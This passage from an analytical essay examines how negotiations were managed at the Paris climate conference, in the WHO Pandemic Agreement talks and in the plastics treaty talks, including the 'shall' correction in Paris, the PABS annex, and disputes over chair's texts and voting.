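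The last stage was much less open. Fabius published his second draft at 9 pm on 10 December and then chaired an "indaba of solutions" through the night with the main delegations, while Peru's environment minister held consultations in parallel. Observers could not attend. Fabius spent the next day in private meetings and issued the final text on 12 December as a single package to accept or reject. Delegations had about four hours to read it, which was short for a treaty, but they had seen two earlier versions that week and could read this one during the day.

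### Differentiation, from consultation to treaty

Countries disagreed most over differentiation, meaning how far the duties of developed countries should exceed those of developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set emission targets only for industrialised countries. The United States would not accept that division again, while many developing countries, including China and India, wanted to keep a clear distinction.

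All delegations in Paris said that the agreement should reflect differentiation, but they disagreed on what that meant. The United States and the EU argued that countries had already differentiated themselves by choosing their own pledges. Malaysia, speaking for a group that included China and India, replied that historical responsibility still lay with developed countries. The African Group proposed wording that would set out duties for each category of country and add flexibility for developing countries, with phrases such as "all countries willing to do so". China and India rejected that phrase, perhaps because it would have invited pressure on them to volunteer.

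In the second week, Fabius gave the issue to Izabella Teixeira of Brazil and Vivian Balakrishnan of Singapore. They discussed it separately for emission cuts, reporting and finance, so a country could accept a sharp distinction on one subject and a softer one on another. They found that it helped when developed countries gave assurances that they would continue to take the lead and would not go back on existing commitments. But on 9 December Balakrishnan told the conference that governments were not yet ready to reveal their final positions. The ministers had narrowed the disagreement, and Fabius had to settle the rest in the closed meetings.

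| Subject | What the ministers reported | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts | Developed countries would keep taking the lead | Developed countries should lead with economy-wide targets; developing countries are encouraged to move towards such targets |
| Reporting | Developing countries would get flexibility and support | One system, with flexibility for developing countries that need it |
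| Finance | Developing countries would have no new legal duties | Developed countries shall provide money; others may do so voluntarily |

The final wording is quite close to what Teixeira and Balakrishnan reported, which suggests that their consultations found common ground. The United States could accept the binding word "shall" on finance, because the Senate had approved a similar duty in the 1992 convention, but not on emission cuts.

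### "Shall" and "should"

The text that Fabius issued on 12 December said that developed countries "shall" lead with economy-wide targets, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts. *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (Friedman, 2015) places "shall" on the 36th line of page 21. Earlier drafts had used "should" for both groups, according to *How one word nearly derailed the Paris climate deal* (The New Daily, 2015).

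The change would have turned the American target into a legal duty. Just Security's *The last-minute “correction” that might have saved the Paris climate accord* explains that the US delegation needed a non-binding accord because it had the support of neither two thirds of the Senate nor majorities in both houses of Congress. US Secretary of State John Kerry told Fabius that the United States could not support the agreement unless the word was changed. King, a journalist at the conference, reported that the outcome of the talks remained uncertain for over an hour.

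Reopening the paragraph for debate would have let other countries ask for changes too. According to NZ Herald, US and French officials instead decided that "shall" was a typing error, which Fabius could correct on his own authority as president. An official from the UN climate secretariat read out the correction along with several others, nobody debated it, and Fabius brought down the gavel on the agreement within minutes.

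Some delegates did not believe the explanation. Tosi Mpanu Mpanu of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, who had co-facilitated two of the small groups in the first week, said that "nobody's buying that", according to Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*. The earlier drafts support the French account, but the correction also decided a point of substance, because it gave the duties of developed and developing countries the same legal status. Third World Network's *Paris Update No. 17* (2015) objects that the United States should have raised the matter openly in the plenary.

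Calling the word a typing error wasn't enough. Nicaragua opposed the deal and saw a chance to win concessions, so Obama and Cuban leader Raúl Castro telephoned its government. The New Daily reports that China also lobbied other countries to allow the change. The secretariat and the French presidency provided a procedure for avoiding a debate, and the large powers made sure nobody demanded one.

Nicaragua spoke only after the adoption, and complained that Fabius had not let it speak beforehand. Fabius could therefore say he had heard no objection, and he avoided the kind of argument Espinosa had with Bolivia.

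### Rival explanations of the result

Scholars disagree about why Paris succeeded. Allan and Roger's *Making the Paris Agreement* lists great-power politics, leadership, learning, pressure from civil society and careful management among the explanations.

The case for management outlined earlier rests on Copenhagen and Cancún, not Paris. In *The management of multilateral negotiations* (2015), Kai Monheim adds that organisers help when they get negotiators to explain the interests behind their positions. The indaba on differentiation seems to have worked this way, since it drew out the assurances developing countries wanted. Joanna Depledge's research on how chairs rely on secretariats also fits the final evening in Paris.

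Milkoreit accepts that management of the talks matters but argues that it can't explain the content of the agreement. A conference president who wants to keep the delegations' trust has to remain neutral between their proposals, so somebody else must have made self-chosen targets the favoured option, and she argues that it was mainly the United States. Obama had to avoid a Senate vote, and the Americans used this constraint to persuade others that no stronger agreement was available.

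Obama needed China's participation to make such an agreement worthwhile. On 11 November 2014, he and President Xi Jinping announced their countries' targets together. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. They also qualified countries' responsibilities with the phrase "in light of different national circumstances", which later went into the Paris Agreement and softened the old division between rich and poor countries.

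Milkoreit explains this cooperation with a "k-group", the smallest set of countries that can produce enough of a shared benefit for each of them to gain by taking part. She sets the threshold at roughly 55 percent of world emissions. In 2015 China produced 25 percent, the United States 13, the EU 10 and India 7, a total of 55 percent. She suggests that Russia and Japan could make up for an American withdrawal, but by her rounded figures those two, China, the EU and India together produced only 50 percent. The United States was therefore harder to replace than she implies, which strengthens her main argument.

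The Copenhagen Accord is a problem for this explanation, because the United States and China backed it too and it failed. Milkoreit replies that by 2015 Obama had done much more to make American promises believable, including new rules on vehicles and power stations. The American and Chinese negotiators had also worked on the details of reporting, and jointly facilitated a group on transparency before Paris. Timing probably mattered as well, since other governments had 13 months to adjust to the 2014 announcement but only a few hours to respond to the leaders' deal in Copenhagen.

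In *The Paris Agreement*, Falkner (2016) emphasises the agreement's design. Earlier talks had tried to divide emission cuts among countries, so a lighter burden for one meant a heavier one for others. The Paris Agreement removed much of that conflict by making pledges voluntary, since nobody could force a major power into drastic cuts. It added international reviews and a "ratchet", under which countries make new and stronger pledges every five years. This explains well why the largest emitters could accept the agreement. But the Copenhagen Accord had the same basic design, so the design can't fully explain the different result.

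### What the comparison can prove

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets that countries chose themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US-China understanding | On the last day | No new one | A year in advance |
| Trust in the host | Low | High | High |
| Delegations openly opposed | Five or six | One | One, heard after adoption |
| Result | Conference took note | Adopted decisions | Adopted a treaty |

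On this evidence, management explains the difference between Copenhagen and Cancún better than the other two factors, because the design was much the same and the United States and China reached no major new agreement in between. The design and their 2014 understanding do more to explain why the larger step of a treaty was possible in Paris.

Three conferences are too few to separate these causes with confidence. Cancún produced decisions rather than a treaty, so governments had less to fear from accepting them. By 2015, renewable energy had become much cheaper, and a new coalition of richer and poorer countries was pressing for a more ambitious agreement. Copenhagen also influenced the two later conferences. Mexico and France had both seen what went wrong there, and its failure may have made governments readier to compromise. Monheim cannot compare Copenhagen with a well-run conference held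 under the same conditions, so he cannot show how much the Danes' mistakes contributed to the failure.

The comparison supports the narrower claim that bad management can waste an agreement that is nearly within reach. In Copenhagen, most governments, including those speaking for the poorest and most vulnerable countries, wanted to adopt the text in front of them and could not. None of the three conferences shows good management persuading a major emitter to accept a binding target it had previously refused. In Paris, the EU eventually dropped its demand for binding targets.

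Adopting a treaty is also a poor measure of success on its own. In 2016, Falkner thought it far from clear that the Paris Agreement would bring the necessary emissions cuts, because governments tend to express lofty aspirations and avoid tough decisions. President Trump took the United States out in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and a second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Neither joining under President Obama nor leaving under Trump required Senate approval.

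## The pandemic agreement and the plastics treaty

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but in early December 2026 governments still could not sign it because they had not finished an annex on its most disputed subject. Governments negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution missed their deadline at the end of 2024, and two sessions that were each supposed to be the last ended without a treaty. Both sets of talks relied heavily on facilitators and inter-sessional work, so those methods alone can't explain why only the pandemic talks produced an agreement.

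### How the pandemic talks reached a text

In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO's members decided to negotiate an agreement on preventing and handling future pandemics. A bureau of six officials, one from each WHO region, ran the talks. Its co-chairs were Precious Matsoso of South Africa and Roland Driece of the Netherlands, and its vice-chairs came from Brazil, Egypt, Japan and Thailand. The bureau wrote drafts of the whole text, while other officials facilitated informal work on individual articles. A facilitator responsible for only one article could learn in detail what each delegation needed from it.

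The members missed their deadline of May 2024 and gave themselves up to another year. Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, replaced Driece as co-chair. Delegates settled the text in April 2025, after 13 formal rounds, nine of which they extended. One of the last disputes was over whether companies could be forced to share their technology. Under the text, they will transfer it "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly.

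The United States had left the negotiations by then. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the country to leave WHO and told officials to stop negotiating the agreement. Its departure probably made consensus easier, but the talks lost the government with the most influence over the pharmaceutical industry.

Slovakia demanded a vote when the text reached the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of members. In committee, 124 countries voted for the agreement, none voted against and 11 abstained. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. WHO's constitution allows the Assembly to adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so Slovakia could not block the agreement alone.

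### Samples in exchange for vaccines

A country that discovers a dangerous new virus has samples and a genetic sequence that others urgently need. Companies use both to develop vaccines, which richer countries then tend to buy first. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to WHO's laboratories, complaining that companies would turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 governments agreed that companies using influenza samples would sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in return.

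The Pandemic Agreement would create a similar system for other pathogens, called Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing. Participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 percent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

The agreement leaves the details to the annex, including who has to sign a contract and on what terms companies receive samples and data. The value of the 20 percent depends on those details, because a company that never signs a contract owes nothing.

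Genetic sequences make this especially difficult because a company can design a vaccine from a downloaded sequence without receiving a sample. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. WHO would then not know which companies had used them and could hardly ask those companies for vaccines. Supporters of anonymous access can reply that scientists already use open databases without registering, and that paperwork in the first days of an outbreak could cost lives. A facilitator might propose letting people download a sequence as soon as they give a name and accept standard terms. That would address the concern about delay, but companies that don't want the obligations would still object.

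### The annex talks through 2026

A new working group, co-chaired by Tovar da Silva Nunes of Brazil and Matthew Harpur of Britain, took over the annex. It was supposed to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2026, but shortly before that meeting its members agreed that they needed more time. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations on Pathogen Access and Benefit* (2026) reports that they would ask for an extension to May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026.

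Two weeks of talks in July brought no consensus. In September delegates discussed what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and even what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates from richer and poorer countries described the mood as calm and saw some convergence. A few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

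The group's bureau scheduled a week of informal inter-sessional meetings in October, some led by co-facilitators, to draft wording for the formal session in November. It also set aside a session with laboratories where, before writing rules for the system, delegates could question people who would have to run it. It asked the secretariat to provide papers on laboratory networks and databases ten days beforehand.

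On 2 November, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that Amprou was returning to join the group's leadership. The November session ended on the 13th without a finished annex, and governments again promised to complete it for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

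Even if they keep that promise, the agreement will not open for signature until two years after its adoption. It will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force. If a pandemic had begun in December 2026, the agreement would not have required any company to provide doses to WHO or any country to share samples.

Governments gained two things from the delay. They settled the wording on subjects such as prevention, research and health workers. They also agreed that the treaty can't be signed until the annex is finished, so richer countries can't bring the duties on disease surveillance into force while the terms for sharing vaccines are incomplete. This protects the bargaining position of countries that expect to supply samples, but it also lets a dispute over database access hold up the rest of the treaty.

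### Limits on plastic production

The plastics talks began with a stronger mandate than any AI forum has. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly asked governments to write a legally binding treaty by the end of 2024, using an approach "that addresses the full life cycle of plastic". Delegates have disagreed ever since about whether the life cycle includes production.

About 100 countries want the treaty to address growing plastic production. They argue that better waste collection can't keep up with it, and more than 8 billion of the roughly 10 billion tonnes of plastic made since the 1950s are now waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production, because most plastic comes from oil and gas. Opponents say that the mandate covers pollution and that each country has the right to use its natural resources. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary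 report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) notes that some of them admitted in small meetings that their reading of "life cycle" was legal and political, not scientific.

Countries negotiating the plastics treaty also disagree about money. Developing countries want a new fund with regular contributions from developed countries, while developed countries prefer existing funds and voluntary payments. Some developing countries with plastics industries fear that the treaty would count them among the donors.

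### Contact groups and the failure in Busan

The negotiating committee divided the treaty among four contact groups, each with two co-chairs. Brazil and Germany handled plastic products, chemicals and production, Ghana and Finland handled waste, and Palau and Australia handled finance. Antigua and Barbuda handled the remaining articles, from the treaty's objective to reporting and compliance, with South Korea and later Japan. The groups passed difficult questions to smaller informal meetings that one or two countries facilitated.

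Luis Vayas Valdivieso, an ambassador from Ecuador, became the committee's chair in 2024. Between sessions he consulted the heads of delegation and circulated non-papers with possible treaty text, while experts worked on finance and on criteria for harmful products. The session in Busan, South Korea, that November was meant to be the last. After three days of contact groups, Vayas revised his text and moved the talks into meetings open only to states. He issued a chair's text on the final Sunday, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25 November* (2024).

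His text left out a reference to chemicals of concern and an article on scope, which would have defined what the treaty covers. Delegates could not agree on the text but accepted it as the basis for another session. IISD's *Inside INC-5* reports that in the closing plenary Mexico spoke for 95 countries that wanted a strong treaty and Rwanda for 85.

Observers were angry about the last two days. Down To Earth's *INC-5* (2024) reports that many questioned whether decisions made behind closed doors were legitimate, and that the resulting text was much weaker. The committee's bureau had foreseen part of the problem. On the first day it stressed that delegates had to know how text would move between the contact groups, the plenary and the legal drafters, according to UNEP's *INC-5 In-Session Bureau Meeting Summaries* (2024).

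### Two chair's texts in Geneva

The committee met again in Geneva from 5 to 15 August 2025. The contact groups resumed, and the text grew until one co-chair called it a "Christmas tree". Even the titles of articles contained brackets. Vayas asked Saudi Arabia to facilitate informal meetings on scope, and it helped to facilitate others. France had given sceptical governments similar roles at the Paris climate talks, but in Geneva this approach did not produce agreement on scope. Delegates asked for more time, but the session ended before they could finish.

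Halfway through, many delegations asked to change the method and discuss issues that cut across several articles. Vayas kept the contact groups going for several more days. On 13 August, two days before the end, he closed them abruptly and issued a new draft. It had no provisions on scope or production limits, made measures on plastic products voluntary and again omitted chemicals of concern.

Dozens of delegations, including the EU, Panama, Kenya and the small island states, objected to the draft. Oil producers also said it crossed their red lines, according to TRT World's *Plastic pollution treaty talks in turmoil as nations reject draft*. India and China were willing to work from it, and India called it "good enough" as a starting point.

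On the 14th, about 15 countries met all day in a small group co-chaired by Chile and Japan. They worked on a package deal covering production, finance, plastic products and decision-making. One delegate said these were the first really constructive talks of the session. Vayas issued a revised text at 12:48 a.m. the next day. The plenary opened at 6:12 a.m., and he told delegates that he was proposing no further negotiations for now.

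| Text | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Chair's text, 1 December 2024 | Delegates accepted it as the basis for Geneva |
| Assembled text, 9 August 2025 | It recorded the contact groups' work, with many more brackets |
| Chair's draft, 13 August 2025 | Governments on both sides of the production dispute objected |
| Revised draft, 15 August 2025 | Some wanted to continue from it, others refused |

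Delegates left without agreeing which of the four to use next.

Countries' comments on the last text were mixed. Norway found it more balanced than the one before, and Kenya thought it better than the Busan text. Japan, which had co-chaired the small group, regretted that the text did not adequately reflect the group's results. Iran complained that the process had excluded a large number of countries, and Thailand criticised "poor" management. Vayas therefore faced objections from inside the small group as well as from countries left out of it, many of which had no reason to trust the package.

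The chair's method damaged trust in the negotiations on the finance article. The contact group had welcomed a simplified text from its co-chairs and was ready to go through it line by line when the chair's draft replaced it. An experienced delegate said the change was "jarring" and "shook the trust" they had built.

### Whether delegates may vote

Rule 38.1 of the committee's draft rules lets two thirds of members adopt a text if every effort at consensus has failed. Saudi Arabia, backed by Iran, India, Brazil and China, challenged the rule in Paris in May 2023, as Eco-Business' *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* recounts. The dispute took up time meant for the treaty. It ended with a statement that members held "different views" on the rule, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 31 May 2023*. Russia, India and the Arab Group insisted in Busan that the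 committee decide all matters of substance by consensus, and delegates agreed to proceed on that basis.

A vote might not have led to limits on production anyway. Two thirds of the 183 countries in Geneva would be 122, and only about 100 want such limits. If abstentions didn't count, 100 votes would be enough only with 50 or fewer votes against. The main producers could also refuse to join a treaty they had opposed. Still, the possibility of a vote would have given opponents a reason to compromise.

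Countries also disagree about how to make decisions after the treaty is adopted. In Geneva, 120 countries proposed that the treaty's future conference of members could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. This would let members strengthen a weak treaty later, even if a few objected. Other countries opposed the proposal, and India wanted consensus even for changes to the annexes.

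### A new chair

Vayas resigned in October 2025. On 7 February 2026 the committee met for a day to choose a successor from three candidates, and Saudi Arabia wanted this decision made by consensus too. The candidates could not agree among themselves, so delegates held a secret ballot. Julio Cordano of Chile won the second round by 92 votes to 53, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Plastic treaty* (2026). That was 63 percent of the vote, short of the two-thirds that a stricter rule might have required. Argentina asked that nobody treat the vote as a precedent.

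Cordano promised that the text would develop "predictably and without surprises", clearly in answer to what had happened in Geneva. He planned online meetings of the heads of delegation every four to six weeks from March. They met in person in Nairobi in the summer and in Bangkok in late September. Because the committee had no single draft, he wrote an informal "aid to negotiations" in August, based on what delegations had told him, and revised it after Bangkok.

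Observers found this process even less open than the old one. Renewable Matter's *Plastic Treaty Civil Society Science Excluded from Nairobi Talks* reports that organisers kept them out of the Nairobi meeting. Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said in Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* that outsiders could no longer tell whether published texts reflected all the options under discussion. Cordano replied that it was up to governments to decide what the treaty contains. That is true, but her complaint was about what the public can see.

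The revised aid, released around the start of December 2026, includes an article on scope. It keeps the phrase about the full life cycle, states that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives", and offers optional wording to exclude either the production of new plastic or only the level of production. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that environmental groups think the text favours industry. Juan Carlos Monterrey, a former negotiator for Panama, said it "takes us further from a treaty". Cordano considers the differences solvable.

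The optional wording at least records the main dispute, which the draft of 13 August 2025 did not. But including one side's preferred exclusion, even as an option, also gives it some standing. Formal talks are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

### Stakes, deferral and trust

Producers have more to lose from the plastics treaty than from the Pandemic Agreement. A limit on plastic production would reduce sales every year, in countries where oil and petrochemicals are a large part of the economy. Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating companies would provide a share of their output during an emergency, and WHO could pay for up to half of that share. This difference fits the results of the two negotiations well. It also fits the trouble over the Pandemic Agreement's annex, where governments slowed down again once they had to define what vaccine makers and other users of the data would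 owe.

The pandemic talks failed in May 2024 and succeeded a year later. Manufacturers faced much the same demands both times, so the stakes can't explain the change. The American departure may have contributed, but governments also had another year to negotiate and a new co-chair, and one case is not enough to tell these causes apart.

Deferring the hardest issue helped the pandemic talks, but it wasn't enough by itself. A draft from April 2024 had already left the details of vaccine sharing until later, and governments still missed that year's deadline. The plastics negotiators could try something similar. Kenya suggested in Geneva that they agree on the elements of a workable treaty and leave the details to future conferences.

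However, deferral would be riskier for the countries that want limits on plastic. In the pandemic talks, both sides need to return to negotiate the annex, because one has samples, the other has vaccines, and the treaty can't start without it. A plastics treaty that dealt only with waste would give oil producers most of what they want. They would have no reason to negotiate limits on production later, and under consensus they could block them indefinitely. The EU has said it can't accept a treaty limited to waste. Leaving production until later might become acceptable if the future conference could vote on it, which is probably why the small group in Geneva treated decision-making as part of the same package. Opponents of limits have little incentive to accept voting, because they could then be outvoted.

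The third explanation is that delegates did not trust Vayas. Concerns about his ability to guide the talks were common before Geneva, and Interplas Insights' *INC elects new Chair of Plastics Treaty Negotiations* says his leadership broke the trust of countries and observers. His texts wasted work, most obviously on finance, and he seems to have misjudged when governments were ready for a clean draft. But countries on both sides objected to the content of the 13 August draft as well as to how he had written it. Australia said in the closing plenary that the countries' red lines were incompatible and left "no pathway for agreement", and a more trusted chair would have faced the same red lines.

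The months since February 2026 are a partial test of this. Cordano has consulted far more regularly than Vayas did and warned delegates before each new text, yet the split over production remains. It is too early to say that trust made no difference, because he has not yet had a formal session in which delegates could make concessions. If the Nairobi talks also fail over production after a year of careful preparation, it will be hard to keep blaming the way Vayas ran the earlier talks.
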